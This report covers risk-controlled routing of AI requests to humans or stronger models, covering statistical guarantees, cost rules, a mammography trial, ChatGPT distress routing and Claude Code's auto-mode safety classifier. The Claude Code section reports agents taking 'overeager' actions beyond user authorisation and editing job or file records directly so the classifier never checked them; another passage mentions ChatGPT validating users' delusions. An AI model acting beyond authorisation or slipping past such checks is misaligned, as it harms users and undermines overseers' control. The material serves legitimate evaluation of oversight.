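The insurer's assistant answers 96.4% of requests correctly, so π = 0.964. For a 1% limit, the right-hand side is (0.036 × 0.99)/(0.964 × 0.01), or about 3.7. The assistant must therefore keep safe requests at at least 3.7 times the rate at which it keeps unsafe ones. For a 0.1% limit, the required ratio is about 37.

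If the 3,000 graded requests have the same overall failure rate as the traffic, they contain 108 failures. The insurer can then compare three policies:

| Requests the assistant keeps | Safe requests kept (TPR) | Unsafe requests kept (FPR) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All account requests, no others | 61.6% | 16.7% | 3.7 |
| The 2,500 lowest scores | 85.8% | 18.5% | 4.6 |
| The 2,000 lowest scores | 68.9% | 7.4% | 9.3 |

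Keeping only account requests just meets the condition, because their true failure rate is exactly 1%. A test on a sample would rarely confirm this. Even 2,000 account requests would usually include about 20 failures, and an upper bound below 1% requires far fewer. Keeping the 2,500 requests with the lowest scores meets the condition in the sample but also fails the test. A threshold can therefore meet the condition even when the sample is too small to show it.

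The condition also gives a rough target for the assessor. Uddin and colleagues show that if the required ratio is *C*, an AUC of at least 1 − 1/(2*C*) is enough when *C* is above 1 and the curve of TPR against FPR is smooth and concave. For the insurer, the target is 0.86. The four type-level failure rates satisfy the condition with an AUC of only 0.78, so meeting the target isn't necessary. The condition depends on how well the score identifies the safest requests, while AUC also measures how well it ranks the rest.

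Their experiments used 35 datasets, each with 2,000 records pairing neural-network settings with the accuracy they produced. A random forest of 1,500 decision trees predicted the accuracy, and a single decision tree was the substitute that required less computation. A request counted as safe if the single tree's error exceeded the forest's by no more than a set tolerance. They used about 300 records from each dataset to choose the threshold.

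With a tolerance of 2.0 and a limit of 20%, 82% of requests were safe. The router sent 66% of requests to the cheap model, and an average of 12% of those were unsafe. With a tolerance of 0.5, 66% of requests were safe, and the router sent 24% to the cheap model. When the cheap model had to beat the forest by one point, 16% of requests were safe, the required ratio was 21, and the router sent it no requests.

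With the limit set at 20%, the router exceeded it in 12% of the cases where it kept any requests. Routing whenever the predicted chance of safety was at least 50% exceeded the limit in 74%. These results support using held-out outcomes to choose thresholds, despite the flaw in the search. The study did not test language models.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that if the overall failure rate μ exceeds the limit α, any method must divert at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of requests. A perfect score would reach this minimum by diverting only failures. For the insurer, the minimum is (0.036 − 0.01)/0.99, or 2.6% of requests. The certified threshold diverts 33% because the score ranks requests imperfectly and the sample is limited.

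### Two meanings of "at most 1%"

Methods that guarantee a failure rate of "at most 1%" may divide by different totals. Some divide the number of failures among kept requests by the number of all requests, which never gives a higher figure than dividing by the number of kept requests.

If the insurer's assistant answered only law questions, it would keep 5% of requests and get 20% of them wrong. That 20% is its accepted failure rate, but accepted failures would make up only 1% of all requests. A customer with a legal question would care about the 20%. Dividing by all requests is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how many wrong answers the assistant gives each month.

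The guarantees also differ in how they account for the chance that the insurer draws an unlucky sample. The binomial tests above give a high-probability guarantee, meaning that at most 5% of samples lead to a threshold that breaks the limit. Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), instead bounds the expected loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is an average over both the sample used to set the threshold and the next request.

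A procedure can meet a limit on expected loss and still sometimes produce a bad calibration. Suppose it produces a failure rate of 0.5% nine times out of ten and 5.5% the tenth time. The average is 1%, which meets a 1% limit, but one insurer in ten would run an assistant whose failure rate is more than five times that limit. An insurer that sets its threshold once and uses it for a year has good reason to want the high-probability guarantee. The expected-loss guarantee is more useful to an operator that recalibrates often and cares about its long-run total.

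Conformal risk control is easy to apply. Let the loss be 1 if the assistant keeps a request and fails on it, and 0 otherwise. The insurer then chooses the highest threshold for which

(kept failures in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 3,000 graded requests and a 1% limit, the requests the assistant keeps may include up to 29 failures. The 2,500 requests with the lowest risk scores include 20, so they pass. The same requests failed the earlier test, but this guarantee is weaker because it measures failures as a share of all requests, not just those the assistant keeps, and it holds only on average.

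The proof requires that making the threshold stricter never increases the loss on any request. This condition holds for accepted failures among all requests, because diverting a request can remove a failure from the count but cannot add one. It may not hold for the accepted failure rate, which rises when the insurer diverts a request that the assistant would have answered correctly. It also may not hold if the insurer counts the paralegal's mistakes, because the paralegal may give a wrong answer where the assistant would have given a right one.

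*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. The first replaces each request's loss at a threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This preserves the guarantee for any sample size but can be very cautious. The second applies the same correction to the average loss instead of to each request. It is less cautious, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit as the sample size grows.

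### Guarantees for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models, but they guarantee different things. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a router that scores several models for each question. It selects every model whose score passes a threshold, rather than only the one with the best score, and combines their answers by voting. It treats abstaining as an extra "model" that is correct when all the others are wrong. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, on average, the selected set lacks a correct option for at most a share α of questions.

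Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven language models and four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than with the original routers and 5.0 points higher than with the best single model. The largest gain over the original routers on a single benchmark was 4.0 points. RACER also made up to 58.6% fewer model calls than a system that called all seven models. However, the guarantee does not cover the final answer. If RACER selects one correct model and two that give the same wrong answer, the selection counts as a success, but a majority vote returns the wrong answer.

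*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses agreement between repeated answers to decide when to call a larger model. A small model answers each multiple-choice question 16 times. Suppose it chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. An answer's score is 1 minus its share of the votes, so A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. The system keeps the set of answers that score below a cut-off, which is determined from held-out questions. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A remains, so the system returns it. With a cut-off of 0.8, A and B both remain, so the question goes to the larger model.

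Each model's set misses the right answer on at most a share α of questions. In a cascade of *K* models, the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer is therefore at most *K*α. With two models and α = 5%, the bound is 10%. Dou and colleagues can lower it to 5% only by assuming that the sets remain equally reliable among the questions on which each model commits to an answer. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption but don't establish it.

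Even the 10% figure is a share of all questions, so if the cascade accepted single answers on only 40% of questions, up to a quarter of those answers could be wrong without breaking the bound. When no model produces a single answer, the system returns the last model's best guess, which the bound doesn't cover.

Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method was more accurate than the best tuned confidence rule for most combinations of family and benchmark, with the largest gains on questions that required reasoning. In their example of the savings, the models cost 1 and 2.7 units per question and the small model settles 80% of questions, so the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54 units, 43% less than always using the larger model.

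In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a total error budget among the models in a cascade. They measure each stage's accepted errors as a share of all questions, because these shares add up to the total error rate. If one stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its accepted failure rate is 20%, but it uses only two percentage points of the budget. An operator can see which stage exceeds its allowance. The method chooses thresholds on some data and checks each stage on separate data. If any stage fails its check, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance.

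They tested a cascade of three models on general-knowledge, mathematics and common-sense questions. Compared with a method that controlled only the total, accepted errors fell by 1.33 to 2.00 percentage points and final accuracy rose by 0.67 to 2.00 points. On the common-sense questions, computing costs also fell by 30%. But the error budget was 45%, which would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers on nearly half of all questions. Passing at that level is weak evidence that the method could certify the limits an insurer would want.

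*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing decision rule and changes as few of its decisions as possible. It shows that the best policy switches to an alternative where switching most reduces the chance of failure, which may not be where failure is most likely. If the assistant fails on 30% of one kind of request and the paralegal fails on 28%, diverting those requests to the paralegal achieves little. The insurer would gain more by diverting requests on which the assistant fails 15% of the time and the paralegal 2%.

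Their method estimates this reduction for each request and uses held-out outcomes to set the threshold. If the alternative never fails, the expected failure rate over all requests is at most the chosen limit. If the alternative can fail, the rate may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*n*)/*n* as the sample size *n* grows, provided that switching helps on average and some further conditions hold. The method met or nearly met its limits in tests on chest X-rays, on MMLU-Pro questions routed between a language model's thinking modes, and on artificial data. It also kept more of the original decisions than random switching did.

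Kotte examined how often a high-probability guarantee on the accepted failure rate was achievable for language models. The tests covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, up to six confidence scores per model, and eight datasets, on tasks such as finding names in text, answering factual questions and extracting data into a fixed format. The search started at the strictest threshold and stopped at the first one that failed, as the fixed-sequence test requires.

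A standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold for only 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and failure-rate limit, with limits of up to 20%. It assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1. A bound that also uses the observed variance certified thresholds for 72 combinations. A third method treats each graded answer as a bet against the claim that the failure rate is too high, and certifies a threshold if the winnings grow large enough. It certified thresholds for 80 combinations, or 11%.

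The main obstacle was the models' error rates. On one set of factual questions, the five smaller models had an average error rate of 80%, so a 10% limit would require any method to divert at least 78% of questions. The 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% on a name-finding task, so at least 15.6% of requests would have to be diverted. With the limit raised to 40%, more combinations could be certified, but still only 28% of the name-finding ones and 13% of the question-answering ones. Combining several confidence scores into one improved the ranking slightly but did not increase the number of certificates.

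## Choosing the safer handling and testing that it is safer

A threshold guarantee covers only the requests the assistant keeps. If the paralegal who receives the rest makes more mistakes on them than the assistant would have, routing harms customers even as the accepted failure rate improves. So the insurer needs a rule that accounts for the paralegal's mistakes, and evidence of how often she makes them.

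### The cost rule

The insurer should route a request when the harm it expects to avoid exceeds the alternative's added cost, delay and expected harm. Let *r* be the chance that the assistant fails on the request, *e* the chance that the paralegal fails, *H* the harm done by a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. In these terms, Shaikh's rule for handing over to an expert who can err is to route when

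*r* > *e* + *c*/*H*.

Suppose a wrong legal answer does $400 of harm on average, a review costs $30, and waiting a day costs the customer the equivalent of $10. Then *c*/*H* is $40/$400, or 10%. If the paralegal errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 15%, and law requests should go to her because the assistant fails on 20% of them. If she errs 25% of the time, the threshold is 35%, and they should stay with the assistant.

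| Who answers law requests | Assistant | Paralegal, 5% errors | Paralegal, 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per request | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Review and delay | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Total per request | $80 | $60 | $140 |
| Wrong legal answers a month | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Failures a month, all requests | 3,600 | 2,850 | 3,850 |

Routing to the second paralegal adds 250 failures a month, but the accepted failure rate is 2.7% with either paralegal. The insurer would discover the added failures only by grading her answers too.

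The insurer won't know exactly how much harm a wrong legal answer does, but a rough figure like $400 may be enough, because routing to the better paralegal is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds about $267. The threshold also differs by request type. If a wrong answer about medicines does $4,000 of harm, and a pharmacist errs 5% of the time at the same $40 per review, the threshold is a 6% AI error rate, and medicines requests should go to the pharmacist.

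A refusal needs no reviewer, but it can harm the customer by leaving a question unanswered. If that harm is $90 for a legal question, refusing is worse than letting the assistant answer and be wrong a fifth of the time. All of this assumes the customer is honest, so suspected misuse needs separate treatment.

### When reviewers are short of time

Suppose an assessor divides the 5,000 law requests into five groups of 1,000, and the better paralegal errs on 5% of each group. The net benefit of a review is the harm it avoids minus its $40 cost.

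| Group of law requests | Assistant's failure rate | Net benefit per review |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 40% | $100 |
| Second | 28% | $52 |
| Third | 18% | $12 |
| Fourth | 10% | −$20 |
| Safest | 4% | −$44 |

With unlimited reviewing time, the insurer would route the first three groups and gain $164,000 a month, compared with $100,000 from routing all law requests. If the paralegal has time for only 1,000 reviews, the threshold has to rise from 15% to at least 28%, so that only the riskiest group exceeds it. The insurer then gives up a benefit of $52 on each request in the second group. The limit therefore has the same effect as adding $52 to the cost of each review, and $52 is the most the insurer should pay, on top of the normal cost, for another review.

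Keeping the threshold at 15% would add 2,000 requests a month to her queue, and the growing delay would soon cancel the benefit of reviewing them. If some questions take longer than others, the insurer should rank them by net benefit per minute instead.

A better risk score also saves reviewers' time. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared ways of choosing which patients to pass to a doctor. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, two methods reached the same F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right. The method that accounted for the model's uncertainty passed on 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the other.

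The saving can be much smaller in practice. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) analysed data from a chest X-ray aid already in use and estimated that routing by predicted disagreement would reduce clinicians' burden by 4.8%. It concluded that the approach could balance risk against workload if it produced fewer false alarms.

### Measuring the alternative on the requests it will receive

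The paralegal's 5% error rate is an average over all law requests, but the insurer would send her the difficult ones. Suppose she errs on 17% of the riskiest group and 2% of the others, which still averages 5%. The net benefit of a review is then $52 in the riskiest group and $64 in the second. If she has time for only 1,000 reviews, she should review the second group and leave the riskiest group to the assistant.

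An average can mislead in the same way when the alternative is another model. A stronger model could fail on 2.5% of the insurer's traffic, compared with 3.6% for the assistant, and still be a bad choice for the law requests that the insurer wants to route. It would average 2.5% if it failed on 25% of law requests and 1.3% of everything else.

The insurer also cannot compare the two handlers' records once routing has begun, because the paralegal gets harder requests than the assistant. Random assignment removes this difference. For a trial period, software picks law requests at random and sends half to the paralegal and half to the assistant. Graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the paralegal passes a question back to the assistant, the result still counts as hers, because the same would happen in normal service.

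With 400 requests each and observed failure rates of 20% and 5%, the difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400), or 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 10.5 to 19.5 points. The paralegal's failure rate has to be more than 10 points lower to justify the $40 cost, and the whole interval is above that. With 200 requests each and the same failure rates, the lower end would be 8.7 points, which would show that she is more accurate but not that she justifies the cost.

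The insurer could compare the handlers more precisely by having both answer every request in the trial. This works for judging the written answers but not for measuring what happens to customers afterwards, since each customer receives only one answer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a whole routed system for reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to either standard reading, in which two radiologists read each scan, or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from routing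 alone.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000 instead of 5.0. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that the system misses fewer dangerous cancers, because some of the extra cancers it finds might never have caused harm. A better measure of misses is the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about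 82 cases compared with 93.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's protocol defined AI support as no worse than standard reading if the results ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The results narrowly met that criterion but did not establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the interval in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The evidence of better detection is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

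Under the cost rule, a system doesn't have to reduce harm if it saves enough work and adds little or no harm. MASAI is good evidence that this software meets that standard in this screening programme. The risk score has clear limits, though. In the retrospective study of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers.

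CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, has had a much weaker test. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from the AI's confidence that disease was present, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis in each past case. It compares the accuracy of the AI and the clinician at each level of confidence. It typically accepts the AI's reading when that confidence is very low or very high and defers to a clinician in between.

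On a set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical practice, without missing more cancers. In simulations that let the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians read only a third as many cases. But all of the data were historical, so the clinicians' opinions came from ordinary work. They might read a scan differently if they knew they were getting it because the AI's result was too uncertain. CoDoC's results assume that they wouldn't. MASAI avoided this assumption by measuring what radiologists did with its system in place.

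### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval first. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they may stop reading them closely. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, a classifier decides instead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person decides.

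Software allows actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the user's project, without sending them to the classifier. The user can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through the classifier's two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding whether to block it.

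Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data elsewhere.

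| | False alarms on real traffic | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes 8.1 percentage points of false alarms but adds about 10.4 points of misses on overeager actions. Under the cost rule, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worthwhile as long as a miss did less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, so the first stage alone might be better where an action could destroy a production database. However, with only the first stage, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after an average of about 235 harmless actions.

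The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, which gives an exact 95% interval of 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement over running without approval, but arguably worse than careful manual review.

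Few users seem to review approval requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

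Reviewers also became less reliable as they worked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. In the cost rule, *e* therefore depends on how many requests the operator routes, so a lower threshold can make every review less useful.

Both handlers faced the same commands, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own work to lose. The published results omit both handlers' false-alarm rates on the study's harmless requests, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval catches little, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with a specialist who reviews a few serious commands a day. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes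 to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work.

### Why the measured miss rate ranges from 11% to 81%

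In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found far more misses. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared computer, and varied how clearly each one identified its target. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also contained similarly named jobs that it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%.

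Fifty-one of these misses were unsafe edits that the classifier never evaluated. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file or cancelling a job, it often edited the project's record of files or jobs directly, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. The classifier evaluated the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions that it evaluated.

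| Test set | Unsafe actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier evaluated | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell them apart, a classifier may need to know who owns each job, and that information is often in the tool output that Anthropic removes. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a job, the classifier can't tell where the agent got the name.

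The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Auto mode missed 53% of unsafe actions in job cancellation but 93% in file deletion, which supplied more than half of all the unsafe actions. Weighting the four kinds of task equally would lower the overall rate from 81% to 75%. Vague targets also make agents more likely to act unsafely. In a larger test without an approval step, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents acted on the wrong object or too broadly in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, and that unclear targets were the main cause of wrong-object errors.

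The classifier's miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions in a company's traffic, so neither 17% nor 70% applies in general. If a tenth of those actions resembled the ambiguous ones and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 22%. To measure its own rate, a company has to sample its own actions, including those the classifier never receives. The test on ambiguous requests used one model and simulated tools in April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so a repeat might well give lower figures.

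Even a perfect measurement of misses would not show how much the gate helps, so Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same requests with no approval step. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 in auto mode. With one run per request, that difference could easily be chance.

### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT routes some messages based on the user's state of mind. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow its safety guidelines more consistently. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that the change followed incidents in which ChatGPT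 had validated users' delusions, and that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

Testing began in late September. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system routes each message separately, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. Many users disliked the change. *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* (2025) describes complaints that ChatGPT changed models without notice and that the switches could feel patronising. Under the cost rule, these complaints count as harm from the alternative. They matter most for false alarms, when a user who is not in distress loses the model she chose and gains nothing.

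In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that updating the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. That figure describes the model update, so it doesn't measure the effect of routing.

Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* also reports that, after the update, the router would send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant instead of GPT-5 Thinking. It quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, now did as well on such questions. If the two models are equally good, the rule is to use the faster one.

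OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind for a different feature, safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. In internal tests on everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. A similar comparison would show how much routing worsens responses for users it flags by mistake. Measuring the benefit is harder, because it would be hard to justify leaving people in acute distress with a model that OpenAI believes is worse. This objection mostly disappears when OpenAI considers two models equally good. OpenAI could then assign flagged messages to the two models at random and have clinicians grade the replies.

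## Measuring reliability after routing has begun

Suppose the insurer's threshold keeps 70,000 of the month's 100,000 requests with the assistant and routes the other 30,000. Graders mark a random 1% of the kept requests and find 3 failures in 700, a rate of 0.4%. This is lower than the old figure of 3.6% only because the assistant has stopped answering the requests it was most likely to get wrong, not because it has improved. Nobody sees how it would have done on those requests, so its failure rate on all requests could be anything from 0.3%, if it would have answered every routed request correctly, to 30.3%, if it would have failed on every one.

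Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

The missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the officer or the algorithm was right about loans that the officer approved and the algorithm would have rejected, but there were no such records for loans that the officer rejected and the algorithm would have approved. Similarly, the insurer can use its graded records to test a stricter threshold but not a looser one.

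Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the failure rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. An insurer could do something similar if two of its offices used different routing thresholds and received the same mix of requests. The insurer would still learn nothing about requests that both offices route.

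### One-sided training data

Routing also biases the assessor's training data. Suppose the assistant keeps only the safest 1,000 of the month's 5,000 law requests and fails on 4% of them. An assessor retrained on those grades would learn that the assistant fails on 4% of law requests instead of 20%, and might start sending it difficult ones again. Graders could detect that mistake from the resulting failures. But if the assessor wrongly rates every question about a foreign policy as risky, the mistake can last indefinitely, because the assistant never answers such a question and so no new grade can show that the rating is wrong.

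*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding some of the missing cases to the training data when experts treat them so consistently that their decisions probably reflect real knowledge. This may be sensible for experienced doctors, but it would be circular for an automatic router, because a router applies its rule consistently even when the rule is wrong.

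Some tasks don't have this problem. If a model predicts how many days a claim will take, the insurer eventually learns the answer whoever made the prediction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that in such cases the model's error is known even when an expert's prediction was used. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the reverse of the bail problem: the correct answer becomes known only if an expert handles the request, and only after a wait in the expert's queue, so the model's accepted answers go unchecked. For legal questions, the insurer's data has gaps for both accepted answers and requests sent to experts unless it pays graders to fill them.

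### Continued random checks

The remedy is to have the assistant also answer a small random sample of the routed requests. Suppose the insurer's software picks 2% of them, or 600, and graders mark 66 of the assistant's answers wrong.

| | Requests | Share graded | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70,000 | 1% | 3 of 700 | 300 |
| Routed | 30,000 | 2% | 66 of 600 | 3,300 |
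| All | 100,000 | | 69 of 1,300 | 3,600 |

Each graded request from the kept group represents 100 requests, and each one from the routed group represents 50. The weighted estimate is therefore (3 × 100 + 66 × 50)/100,000, or 3.6%. Pooling the grades without weights gives 69/1,300, or 5.3%, because routed requests make up 46% of the graded sample but only 30% of the traffic.

This calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting. Let *N* be the number of requests, let *y* be 1 if the assistant fails on a request and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the probability that the insurer grades that request. The estimate is

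failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*/π,

where the sum covers only the graded requests. A failure enters the sum with probability π and then counts 1/π times, so on average it counts exactly once. The standard error here is 0.42 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 4.4%. A uniform random sample of 1,300 requests would have a standard error of 0.52 points, so checking the risky group more heavily has improved the estimate.

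The formula works only if every request has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Software should therefore select the requests at random and record the probability. If staff skip long requests, the recorded 2% is wrong for them, and the weights can't correct the error. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If the insurer checked only one in 1,000 of its riskiest requests, a single failure among those checked would raise the estimated overall rate by one percentage point.

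As in prediction-powered inference, the insurer can reduce the chance error by using predictions for requests that nobody grades, in this case the assessor's. If *r* is the predicted risk, the estimate becomes

failure rate = (1/*N*) [Σ *r* over all requests + Σ (*y* − *r*)/π over graded requests].

Suppose the assessor predicts 3,000 failures among the 30,000 routed requests, including 63 among the 600 that graders checked. The graders found 66, three more than predicted. Each checked request represents 50 routed ones, so the correction is 3 × 50 = 150 and the estimate is 3,150 failures. Scaling up the graders' count alone would give 66 × 50 = 3,300. The corrected estimate is lower because the checked requests seem slightly harder than the rest, judging by the assessor's scores. A poor assessor makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the insurer knows π and didn't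 train the assessor on the same grades.

Random checks also let the insurer test a looser threshold. Suppose 100 of the checked requests have scores just above the current threshold and the assistant fails on one of them. They represent 5,000 requests, so accepting those would add about 50 failures a month and bring the failure rate among accepted requests to 350/75,000, or roughly 0.5%. But a true failure rate above 5% could also produce one failure in 100, so the insurer should grade more requests from that range before moving the threshold.

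### Learning to route from partial records

Routers that learn in service usually have the same gap in their data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) works with "bandit feedback", meaning the system receives a result only for the option it chose.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, measured the effect of ignoring this selection when training a router. They took 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 language models and simulated a service's records by keeping one model's result per prompt, favouring models that had answered well. With accuracy as the only goal, a router trained without allowing for the selection scored 66.9. Their best method scored 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's result.

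Inverse weighting contributed little to the gain. Predicting each model's results separately scored 83.3, and a similar method trained on estimates like those in the second formula scored 83.5. The simulation was also an easy case, because every model had some chance of being selected for every prompt. With a fixed threshold, the assistant never answers routed requests, and reweighting the router's records cannot supply the missing results.

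The same limit applies to the router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It chooses models partly at random during training but always takes the highest-rated one in service, so its records after launch would not show how the other models would have done. On familiar tasks it averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's results. Since it had less information than those two routers, its lead over them must come from other differences in design.

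Routing can be much worse when only one model's answer to each request is graded. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 60,000 prompts and six models. It measured regret, the total quality lost by not choosing the best model for each prompt. After 20,000 rounds of grading, regret was 1,568 when graders saw only the chosen model's answer and 74 when they saw all six. Grading all six answers required six times as many grades, but even 2,000 rounds of it, or 12,000 grades, reduced regret to 441. Part of the gap may arise because the router that gets one grade per round deliberately tries models whose quality is uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason to grade the assistant and the paralegal on the same requests.

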